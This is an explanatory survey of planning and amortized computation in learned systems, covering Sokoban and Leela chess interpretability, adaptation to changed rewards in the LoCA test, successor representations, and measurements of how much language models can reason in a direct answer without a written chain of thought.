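*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that, unlike Leela's network, had no searches to learn from. The agent learned Sokoban by trial and error over 250 million steps, without a model of the game or any planning algorithm. Its recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself three times before each action and carries the results over to the next step.

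Bush and colleagues say that a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To look for plans, they trained simple probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes that read the network's activations for just that square did far better than probes that read the board itself.

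The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In the examples shown, the network extends several routes at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes it begins with a short route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. These replacements are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are weaker than the other evidence because they come from selected examples.

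The evidence that the agent acts on its plans is much stronger. The researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same result, and the agent normally took the short one. They then changed the agent's activations to represent a plan that never used the short route and started along the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route when they changed each of the network's three layers. For comparison, they also made random changes of similar size.

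| Change to the activations | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Extra time also improves the plans. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the routes they decoded from its activations matched its later moves steadily better. During training, extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the point when its representations of future moves became clear.

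*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that extra thinking steps help most on levels with long solutions. Without them, the agent pushes its first box onto a target about four steps too early. This can make a Sokoban level unsolvable, because a box in the wrong place may block the others for good. With more time, the network probably finds a plan that takes the remaining boxes into account.

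These agents plan at decision time without a separate search program, and unlike Leela's network, they can use additional time. Planning itself may not require recurrence, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network that plays Sokoban. Such internal planning might help explain why the MuZero agents of Hamrick and colleagues still solved most of their Sokoban puzzles without search, although nobody has looked for it in those agents.

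### Correct moves that later layers override

The network can find a move through internal look-ahead and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the same version of Leela's network layer by layer. For each layer, they switched off everything that later layers add and passed the result to the network's output stage, which produced a full set of move probabilities. Playing strength rose from 609 Elo after the first layer to 1,670 after the second-to-last and 2,268 for the complete network.

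The network often ranked a puzzle's correct move first at an earlier layer but ranked another move first in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues used filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues to collect 8,648 such puzzles, along with 23,601 that the network solved. The correct move led to checkmate in nearly half of the 8,648 puzzles.

An earlier layer could rank the right move first by luck or through a crude preference for captures and checks, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the overridden puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

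Another test used 2,068 overridden puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the single connection in the layer-12 head removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting all the head's other connections did so in 9.8%. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. Look-ahead was therefore necessary for the correct move to rank first at that layer in a good share of these puzzles. The true share may be higher, because the information can take other routes.

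The network usually drops the correct move very late. In 63.4% of the overridden puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward step. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of all overridden puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves affected features such as king safety and threats, and found that late layers increasingly favoured safe play.

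To test whether this preference causes the errors, they altered the activations near the end of the network so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. They chose the size of the change using one set of puzzles, then applied it to the overridden puzzles. The network then solved 71.7% of the overridden puzzles.

This supports their explanation, but the figure probably overstates how often a preference for safety was the whole problem. Puzzle solutions are very often sacrifices, so almost any push towards aggression should help. In the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change also solved 34.4% of those it had not solved at any layer, where there was no correct answer to uncover. It solved 519 more puzzles in total and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Sandmann and colleagues did not test whether the altered network plays better games, and it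 may well play worse, as the copy of Chessformer that Miłosz and colleagues trained on puzzles did.

These errors are part of the amortization gap. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the overridden puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have been trained to play the solution. Its preference for safe moves presumably helps in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where a safe move is wrong.

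### What one real move adds

Leela's own value estimates could correct most of these errors if the moves were first played on an internal board. In 97.0% of the overridden puzzles, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. Its average estimate of the player's winning chances rose from 21.6% in the starting position to 75.6% after the correct move.

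A program that compared next positions by value would therefore probably catch most of these errors. However, the 97.0% figure covers only two moves per puzzle, and a program that compares all legal moves might overrate one of the others. Still, in the ChessBench tests, Leela solved more puzzles by comparing next positions than by playing the policy's first choice, which suggests that most of the benefit remains when a program compares all the moves.

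Tree search also recovers the solutions, but it can be slow because it gives fewer visits to moves the policy rates as unlikely. The table shows how often Leela found the first move of the overridden solutions. In the second row, the search took its policy from the second-to-last layer, before most of the overriding happens.

| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
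| Normal policy | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Second-to-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

Removing the last layer would be a poor fix, because the second-to-last layer finds the right move on only 76.7% of the puzzles that the complete network solves and plays about 600 Elo points weaker.

### When an agent must contain a world model

The experiments so far concern particular networks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about agents that can pursue many different goals. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, which is the same kind of model a planner uses.

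The agent in the theorem receives a goal along with its observations. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The environment must be fully visible and have a finite number of states, its probabilities must stay constant, and every state must be reachable from every other. Then anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

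|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the true probability is 0.5 and the failure rate is 20%, the error is at most 0.25 for goals with 11 sub-goals and 0.08 for goals with 101. An agent that succeeds at longer sequences of sub-goals must therefore have learned a more accurate model.

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot in a slippery corridor will try to step forward ten times. It meets its goal if it first presses the left button and then at most six steps succeed, or if it first presses the right button and then more than six succeed. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. Repeating the test with different thresholds narrows down the probability that a step succeeds.

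Richens and colleagues also tried a version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

None of this covers a network trained for a single goal. If the robot only has to reach the far end of the corridor, it should always step forward, whether a step succeeds 90% of the time or 50%, so its choices don't reveal the probability. Leela's policy network likewise has no input for a goal other than winning, so we can't query it about others. Chess and Sokoban also break the condition that every state be reachable from every other, since captured pieces don't return and a box pushed into a corner stays there.

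A second theorem in the same work covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach with their next action. Such an agent's choices give no information about the probabilities.

A network trained for a single goal may still contain a model. The Sokoban agent had one goal, and its activations represented where its actions would move the boxes. But the theorem doesn't require a single-goal network to contain a model, and where the theorem does apply, it shows only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent plans with one. Training for one goal can also leave large parts of the environment poorly modelled. For example, MuZero's learned model was less accurate for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to take, and a new goal might require those sequences.

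## What happens when the goal changes after training

A trained value function stores only a total, with no record of the separate rewards that went into it. If one of those rewards later changes, the total stays the same until further training corrects it. Lookahead search adds up the rewards again at every decision, so the same change can alter its choice immediately. A value function can become outdated in this way even if the system learned the right goal in training, so this problem is separate from learning a wrong goal.

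### Rats that press for food they no longer want

Psychologists study the same problem in animals with a procedure called outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray. The experimenters then make the food unattractive while the rat is away from the lever, either by feeding the rat until it is full or by pairing the pellets with a drug that makes it ill. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering any food, so it can't learn during the test that pressing now brings something it dislikes.

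*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that the result depends on the amount of training. Moderately trained rats press the lever less after the pellet is devalued, but rats trained for much longer keep pressing, even though they would refuse the pellet if offered it.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain this with two systems in the brain. The habitual system stores one number per action, as an action-value function does. The deliberate system searches a tree of consequences that includes the food itself. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain about an action's value. Tree search is more reliable early on because it can apply each new observation to every action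 that leads to the observed situation. But each step of search adds some error, so after enough experience the stored values become more reliable.

Lesion studies in rats support this distinction. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it.

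Long training does not always produce a habit. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) describes rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,050 rewarded presses, they still pressed less once the food had lost its value. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed experimental attempts to induce habits in people. Bouton also found that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make a rat that presses out of habit sensitive to the food's value again. A distilled network running without search has no separate planning system to fall back on, unless it has learned to look ahead internally.

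### A corridor with two exits

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor. Exit T1 is 10 steps away and gives a reward of 4. Exit T2 is 14 steps away in the other direction and gives a reward of 2. Each step, including the last, multiplies the reward by 0.97. Going to T1 is worth 4 × 0.97¹⁰ = 2.95 and going to T2 is worth 2 × 0.97¹⁴ = 1.31, so the agent learns to head for T1. Then T1's reward drops to 1, and going there is worth only 0.74.

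A distilled network still assigns 2.95 to the starting position, so the agent walks to T1 and collects 1. Its value function does not store 1.31 anywhere. Even a first step towards T2 has a stored value of 2.78, because that value is based on the agent turning round and going to T1 afterwards.

Suppose the agent has a model with the new reward and searches five steps ahead. Neither exit is within five steps, so the search uses the old values at its leaves. Moving five steps towards T1 is still valued at 2.95, against 2.18 for T2, so the agent sets off for T1. Once T1 is within range, the search finds that its reward is only 1. But the old values of the positions around it are all above 3, so the agent moves back and forth near the exit and gets no reward, which is worse than it would do without search.

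A search that follows both routes to the end and counts only the rewards there finds 0.74 for T1 and 1.31 for T2, so it chooses T2. Searching deeper is not enough if the search still uses the old values. A 14-step search that applied them to every unfinished route would value moving back and forth in front of T1 at 2.46, more than either exit.

### The LoCA test

In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) turned this situation into a test called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. It uses the same rewards and has three phases:

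1. The agent trains on the original task, in which T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, until its estimates settle.
2. T1's reward drops to 1. The agent now trains only in a small area around T1 that it cannot leave except through the exit, so it experiences the new reward and nothing else.
3. The agent trains on the changed task from starting positions everywhere. At regular intervals, the researchers pause the training and place the agent about midway between the exits to see whether it goes to T2.

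Like the rats, the agent learns about the new outcome separately from the decisions that lead to it. An agent that can work out the consequences of its decisions should go to T2 from the start of the third phase.

The score, called regret, is the share of test runs that fail to reach T2 in time, multiplied by the number of training steps between pauses and summed over all the pauses. An agent that fails every run for 1,000 steps and then always succeeds has a regret of 1,000. The table gives regret in thousands for a small grid world with a discount of 0.97. The middle column shows agents that learned the changed task from scratch.

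| Method | From scratch | After the first two phases |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, full planning | 7.29 | 0.00 |
| The same, learning at a tenth of the rate | 78.79 | 0.00 |
| Learned model, one value update per step | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Sarsa | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |

Full planning here means applying the Bellman equation to all states repeatedly until the values stop changing. Like Q-learning, Sarsa has no model, but this version also passes each result back along the steps that led to it. The second row shows that the test separates planning from speed of learning. The agent in that row was the slowest of the five to learn from scratch, yet it adapted perfectly because it had an accurate model by the end of the second phase and planned with it.

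Every agent in the test keeps learning during the third phase. A deployed network with fixed weights would keep going to T1 indefinitely in the same situation, because it no longer learns.

### MuZero on a hill

Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, with its search switched on, in a version of Mountain Car, a task in which a cart with a weak engine has to build up momentum to climb a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill, and the agent reached T2 by bringing the cart almost to a stop at the bottom. MuZero's lowest regret was 2.24, against 7.30 for Sarsa. With other settings, MuZero's regret was as high as 6.12. Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations made no substantial difference.

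MuZero had clearly learned something useful for the changed task, since its best version was slower than Sarsa when both started from scratch (15.21 against 12.55). But it did not adapt immediately, even though the task was simple. An exit was typically 80 to 120 steps away, so most of its simulations probably ended at leaves with outdated values, as in the five-step search in the corridor.

Training probably did little to correct those values during the second phase. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) points out that MuZero saves each position with the value estimate from its search, then later trains the value network on those estimates. For positions outside the area around T1, the saved estimates still reflect the old reward, so continued training reinforces the outdated values.

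Wan and colleagues also criticise the regret score because almost any learning agent eventually adapts in the third phase, and better exploration can speed this up as much as a model can. The difference between 14.92 and 39.52 is therefore weak evidence about planning. In their version of the test, the only criterion is whether the agent reaches near-optimal performance across the whole environment during the second phase, while it is still training around T1. MuZero, with a regret of 2.24, fails by that criterion.

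### Why agents with models fail to adapt

Wan and colleagues first compared three simple agents that all learned a model of the grid world. All three did about equally well on the original task, but only one adapted when the reward at T1 changed. It updated the values of states chosen at random from the whole grid, so the new reward gradually changed values everywhere.

The second agent updated only the value of the state it was in. It stayed near T1 throughout the second phase, so the values elsewhere never changed. The third agent updated random states but used a model that predicted two steps ahead. The second step depends on what the agent does next, so the model's predictions still reflected the old policy. Van Seijen and colleagues had found the same with this kind of model. Predicting five steps at a time instead of one lowered regret from 42.98 to 34.51 when learning from scratch,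 but raised it from 1.68 to 34.77 after the reward change.

In the second phase, both agents that failed earned less than Sarsa, which had no model. Sarsa still went to T1 and collected a reward of 1, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, much like the agent with the five-step search in the corridor.

The researchers then tested two larger systems on a simulated arm that has to reach one of two targets, with camera images as input. PlaNet plans with its learned model at each decision, while DreamerV2 uses a learned model to train a policy in advance. Neither system adapted to the changed reward. Both train their models on a replay buffer of past experience. When the buffer kept the old data, the model continued to overestimate the reward at T1. When the researchers cleared the buffer at the start of the second phase, the model learned the new reward at T1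 but forgot the rewards everywhere else, a failure called catastrophic forgetting, because it was training only on experience from around T1.

PlaNet's failure shows that search at deployment is not enough to adapt to a new goal if the model still predicts the old reward. An operator who knows exactly what has changed could avoid this by entering the new reward directly, but only if the search uses a separate reward function that people can edit, whereas PlaNet's is a trained network.

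### Repairs

Wan and colleagues got one agent to adapt by using a simple linear model, in which learning about one state hardly affects the predictions for others. A neural-network version of the agent failed to adapt because of the same conflict between outdated data and forgetting.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) resolves this conflict by changing which data the buffer discards. A standard buffer deletes the oldest experience first, wherever it came from. The paper's buffer deletes the oldest experience from states close to the new one, using a learned measure of how many actions apart two states are. This removes old data about T1 and keeps old data about T2. PlaNet, DreamerV2 and the previously unsuccessful neural-network agent all adapted with this buffer. In Mountain Car, the new buffer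 held about 30,000 experiences, while the best standard buffer failed even with 4.5 million.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) splits up the model as well. Its agent groups states by reward and gives each group its own reward predictor. If an unexpected reward appears in a group, the agent deletes that group's old data and retrains only that predictor. The agent adapted much faster than the agents with local forgetting, including in tests where the rewards were noisy and the area around T1 became slippery.

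These tests favour both repairs. A target in the arm task is only about 25 actions away on average, and the states in LoCA fall into three clear groups (T1, T2 and everything else). Many real tasks have no such groups. The agents also need to train after the change, so neither repair would help a network with fixed weights.

When retraining is possible, a model can still make it much more effective. *Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation* (2026) used a simulation to test controllers for injecting carbon dioxide underground. A leak in the simulation changed the physics and added a penalty to the reward. The best controllers retrained with a model recovered to high scores, while those retrained directly on new experience scored poorly throughout. However, the results with a model varied widely with the type of model used.

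### Storing where a policy goes

The successor representation is a compromise between storing values and searching. It stores a matrix M, in which M(*s*, *s′*) is the discounted number of visits to state *s′* that the agent can expect if it starts in *s* and follows its policy. The value is then

V(*s*) = Σ M(*s*, *s′*) · R(*s′*)

where the sum runs over all states. Because the rewards are separate from the visits, anyone can replace R and get new values with one multiplication. The matrix needs more storage than a value function, 10,000 numbers instead of 100 for an environment with 100 states.

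In the corridor, the trained policy always goes to T1, so M is 0.74 for T1 and 0 for T2. With the old rewards, this gives a value of 0.74 × 4 = 2.95. With the new rewards, it gives 0.74, which is correct for this policy. The agent can therefore calculate that its plan has lost most of its value, but it can't find the better plan because M contains no information about what happens when it goes to T2. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) states that, in general, the successor representation alone does not determine the best policy for a new reward.

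A matrix learned from random wandering covers more of the environment. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated an agent that explored a maze at random and was then placed at a location to learn that it contained a reward. From a distant starting point, the agent immediately took the shortest path to the reward. Random wandering is not always enough. In the corridor, a matrix learned this way would still favour T1, giving a value of 0.155 to the next position towards T1 and 0.144 to the next position towards T2. A wandering agent takes many more steps to reach an exit than one that walks straight there, so discounting lowers the value of T2 more, because T2 is further away.

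The agent failed when the researchers blocked a path instead. It learned about the barrier while standing next to it, which updated M only for that position. The entries for earlier positions still included visits to places beyond the barrier, so the agent would have walked up to it before looking for another route.

People show a milder version of this pattern. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which participants learn two sequences of three images, each ending in a reward. The experimenters then show only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final images swapped, and ask which starting image the participants prefer. Either swap changes the right answer. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people adjusted more easily to changed rewards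 than to changed sequences. A pure successor representation would not adjust to changed sequences at all, so people probably combine it with some replanning.

### Several policies and several goals

Chess and camera images have far too many possible states for a matrix with an entry for every pair. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) replaces the states with a short list of features, such as "reached T1" or "energy used". The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the network learns how much of each feature a policy will accumulate. A new goal is then a new set of weights. This works only for rewards that can be written as such a sum. *Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke, 2021) removes the restriction by learning how likely each feature value is to occur, but its predictions are still for a particular policy.

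Storing several policies helps when the goal changes. *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (2019) describes a method that evaluates each stored policy under the new reward, then chooses the action with the highest value under any of them. If the agent had learned one policy for each exit, it would compare 0.74 with 1.31 and go to T2 without any search. But someone must have trained the T2 policy while T1 was still the better exit.

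Another option is a goal-conditioned value function, V(*s*, *g*), which estimates the value of state *s* when the goal is *g*. Training can use the same experience for many goals, because a walk that ended at T2 shows how to reach T2 whatever the agent was trying to do. If reaching the chosen exit counts as 1, the starting position is worth 0.74 for T1 and 0.65 for T2. Multiplying each value by that exit's current reward and picking the larger result gives the right choice before and after the change.

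The new goal still has to resemble the goals in training. A network that has only learned to reach single locations cannot be given the goal "reach T2 without passing the middle of the corridor", and it may respond unpredictably to a goal far outside its training range. Most of the chess networks discussed so far have no goal input, so getting one to play for a draw would require retraining it or adding a search with a different scoring rule. The search would still need suitable leaf values.

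The table compares how the options respond if nobody retrains the network.

| What the system stores | A familiar outcome becomes worth more or less | A familiar route closes |
|---|---|---|
| State or action values | No response | No response |
| Successor representation of one policy | Correct value for that policy, but possibly no better alternative | No response |
| Successor features of several policies | Chooses using the stored policies | No response |
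| Goal-conditioned values | Can switch to another goal covered in training | No response |
| Model, with a search that reaches the outcomes | New plan | New plan, once the model includes the closure |

For agents covered by the theorem of Richens and colleagues, an operator could recover from a closed route without retraining the network. The operator would extract the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, correct the ones that have changed, and run a search on the result. This would bring back the computation that search requires, and extracting the probabilities means querying the agent on a large number of goals.

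## Language models that answer without visible reasoning

A language model can also spend more or less computation on an answer. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. If the model writes a chain of thought first, it makes hundreds or thousands of passes before it answers, and each pass can use everything written so far. If it answers directly, the first token of the answer comes from a single pass, much as a chess network without search plays the move its policy ranks highest.

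### How a chain of thought differs from search

Tree search uses a model to generate positions, a value function to evaluate them and a formula to select which to explore next. A chain of thought usually has none of these as separate parts. One network proposes each step, works out what follows and evaluates the result, all in one sequence of text. It may go back and try another approach but, unlike in MCTS, this isn't guaranteed. AlphaZero's search gives a certain result when it reaches checkmate, whereas a language model without tools can check a step only against its own estimate of whether it is correct.

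Findings that depend on the search tree therefore don't carry over to language models, including convergence on the minimax value, the Elo gained per simulation and the rate at which training can replace search. Findings about the network mostly still apply. Like a chess network, a standard transformer performs a fixed number of sequential steps before producing the first token of its answer, and a student model still learns its teacher's mistakes.

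A change of goal is probably less of a problem for a language model than it was for the agent in the corridor. It usually receives its goal in the prompt, so even when it answers directly, it resembles a goal-conditioned value function. It can follow a new instruction without retraining if its training covered similar ones.

As with MuZero, the benefit of extra computation depends on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the accuracy of several small models with and without written reasoning, including these two:

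| Task | Gemma 2 9B, direct | With reasoning | Qwen 2.5 7B, direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 78.4% | 88.6% |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% | 87.0% |
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 75.2% | 87.0% |
| Social | 89.8% | 88.6% | 87.0% | 86.4% |

Reasoning can also hurt. The smallest model tested, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, fell from 77.6% to 67.2% on anachronisms.

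Search can reveal that a network's values are inconsistent, as in the example of moves A and B, but written reasoning does this less reliably. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), Qwen3 models compared pairs of entities on a numerical property and also predicted the number for each entity. With written reasoning, the comparisons were more accurate and agreed more often with the model's own numbers, but some inconsistency remained. In many of the examples the researchers read, the model seemed to pick an answer before recalling any numbers. Tree search can't do this, because it chooses its move from the values it has collected.

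### Getting a direct answer

An operator can switch off a chess program's search completely, but a language model asked for only the answer may still reason in its reply. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how often this happens. They asked 29 open-weight models for a final answer without working, on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and a set of logic and language tasks. On both mathematics benchmarks, 43% of the replies were longer than 16 tokens. About two thirds of these long replies contained a real reasoning step, compared with at most 1% of the short ones.

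The researchers also forced direct answers by writing the opening of the answer for the model and stopping it after 16 more tokens. On the MATH-500 questions that had drawn long replies, the models were right 17.7% of the time when forced, 38.0% when asked to answer directly, and 46.9% with a full chain of thought. On the other questions, forced and requested answers were about equally accurate, so the forcing itself probably did little to reduce accuracy.

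The measured benefit of reasoning depends heavily on whether the model is asked for a direct answer or forced to give one. The team ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. A chain of thought raised its score by 2.7 percentage points over requested direct answers and by 16.0 over forced ones. Only the larger figure measures what the model loses when it can't write out any reasoning. Of 20 earlier comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed, 16 had left the model free to reason in its "direct" answer, so those 16 may well have understated the loss.

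The models in the panel that scored higher when forced to answer without reasoning also gained more from reasoning. On MATH-500, each extra point of forced-answer accuracy was associated with about one extra point of gain. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because a model that is nearly always right without reasoning has little left to gain.

### Training on reasoning or on answers

Developers use the word "distillation" for two procedures that have different effects on how much computation an answer takes. In trace distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers. It still writes out its reasoning at deployment, though each token takes less computation if the student is smaller. The equivalent in chess would be to train a smaller network and keep running the search. Only answer distillation is amortization, because the student sees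 just the question and the final answer in training and learns to go straight from one to the other.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, studied six student models trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason by reinforcement learning. The students averaged 90.0% accuracy on six tasks, up from 85.7% for the corresponding models without this training. But they were worse at adjusting the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. The teacher wrote more on problems that took people longer to solve, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.34 for the students and 0.53 for the models without the training. The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer. Human solving time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for a language model, but the results suggest that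 students learn to copy the length of the reasoning more easily than the decision about when to stop.

In 2024, an early experiment with answer distillation used Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B as both teacher and student. The researchers had it answer unlabelled questions using slower methods, such as rephrasing the question first. They threw away the intermediate text, kept answers that agreed across repeated attempts, and trained the model to give those answers directly.

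Distillation worked on several tasks. When asked to join the last letters of several words, the model scored 30.0% answering directly and 44.5% when it rephrased the question first. After distillation it scored 98.0% answering directly. Part of that gain came from training on the task itself, since training the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, reached 69.5%. The majority answer from eight attempts is also a better training target than a single attempt. On questions about a series of coin flips, distillation kept nearly all of the benefit of rephrasing (56.1% directly, 77.2% with rephrasing and 75.7% after distillation). It also preserved the benefit of a method that removes the user's opinion from a question before answering. A model distilled to choose the better of two replies agreed with people more often than its slower teacher did, and generated only four tokens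 per judgement.

The method failed on GSM8K, where the model's direct answers remained poor after training on 7,461 answers produced by chain of thought. Only 57% of those training answers were correct, which limited what the model could learn. The structure of the problems probably matters too, because each step in a word problem usually needs the result of the one before. By contrast, a network can find the last letters of several words in parallel, and the side a coin ends on depends only on the number of flips. Deng, Choi and Shieber got better results in 2024 by removing the written steps gradually during training, but their models still did worse than models that wrote out their reasoning.

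Newer models have largely overcome this failure. On GSM1k, a similar set of school problems, GPT-5.5 scores 84% and GPT-6 Astra 97% without any written reasoning. OpenAI has not published enough about how it trained these models to show how much of the improvement comes from answer distillation, larger networks or changes in architecture.

Small models may also come closer to a correct direct answer than their output suggests. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activations from a model's chain of thought and inserted them into its processing of a direct question. For each question, they used the activations that led to the correct answer to calculate a direction in which to shift the model's last activation before it replied. Across 25 tasks, this shift raised the direct accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46%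 to 85%, higher than the 69% it reached with a chain of thought. However, finding each direction required the correct answer, so some of the improvement may come from that information, and the method can't be used on questions whose answers are unknown. The researchers suggest training models to move their activations in these directions.

### Time horizons without written reasoning

Accuracy on one benchmark is a poor measure of how much thinking a model can do in a direct answer. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues express it in human working time in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding, knowledge and tool use. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to keep the models from reasoning before they answered.

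For each question, the team estimated how long a person would need with pencil, paper and a calculator. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β log *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time, and β is negative because questions that take people longer are harder for the model. The model's 50% time horizon is exp(−α/β), the value of *t* at which the curve crosses 50%.

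GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). The evaluator METR had found that the horizon for software tasks doubled every 182 days when models could reason in writing. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to the years after GPT-4, when most progress came from written reasoning.

Their second measure of difficulty was the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, another OpenAI model, needed to solve the question. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, with a doubling time of 437 days. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the human times, so it is reassuring that the two measures agree fairly well on the trend. Some questions test recall more than reasoning, which may raise the horizon. Models trained to reason aloud may also do worse than they could when forced to answer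 immediately, which would lower it. The confidence interval for GPT-5.5 alone runs from under a minute to about an hour.

GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is well above the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* applied 37 of the benchmarks to it and confirmed that the model used no hidden reasoning tokens. These are some of the accuracies:

| Task, answered without reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
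|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, so there were too few hard questions to pin down its time horizon. The fitted curve put it at 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a confidence interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter objected that Astra might well succeed on some tasks of two hours or more, and that the data support only a figure above 8 minutes.

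The result also depends heavily on the required success rate. With the imaginary benchmarks included, Astra's horizon at 80% success was only a minute and a half. Horizons on individual benchmarks ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to more than two hours, so a single figure is a poor guide to what Astra can do on a particular task.

In an informal test, Subramani measured dependent steps instead of minutes. The questions required a chain of facts, and the model had to answer immediately. In one group, the model had to identify a national capital, recall the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The table shows how accuracy changed as the description of the capital became less direct. GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier OpenAI model.

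| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Long chains of dependent steps are especially hard to do in a single pass. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle about four or five such steps and Sol two or three. A person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes for the hardest question, so a model with a time horizon of 15 minutes or more can still fail on some two-minute problems.

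### Opaque serial depth

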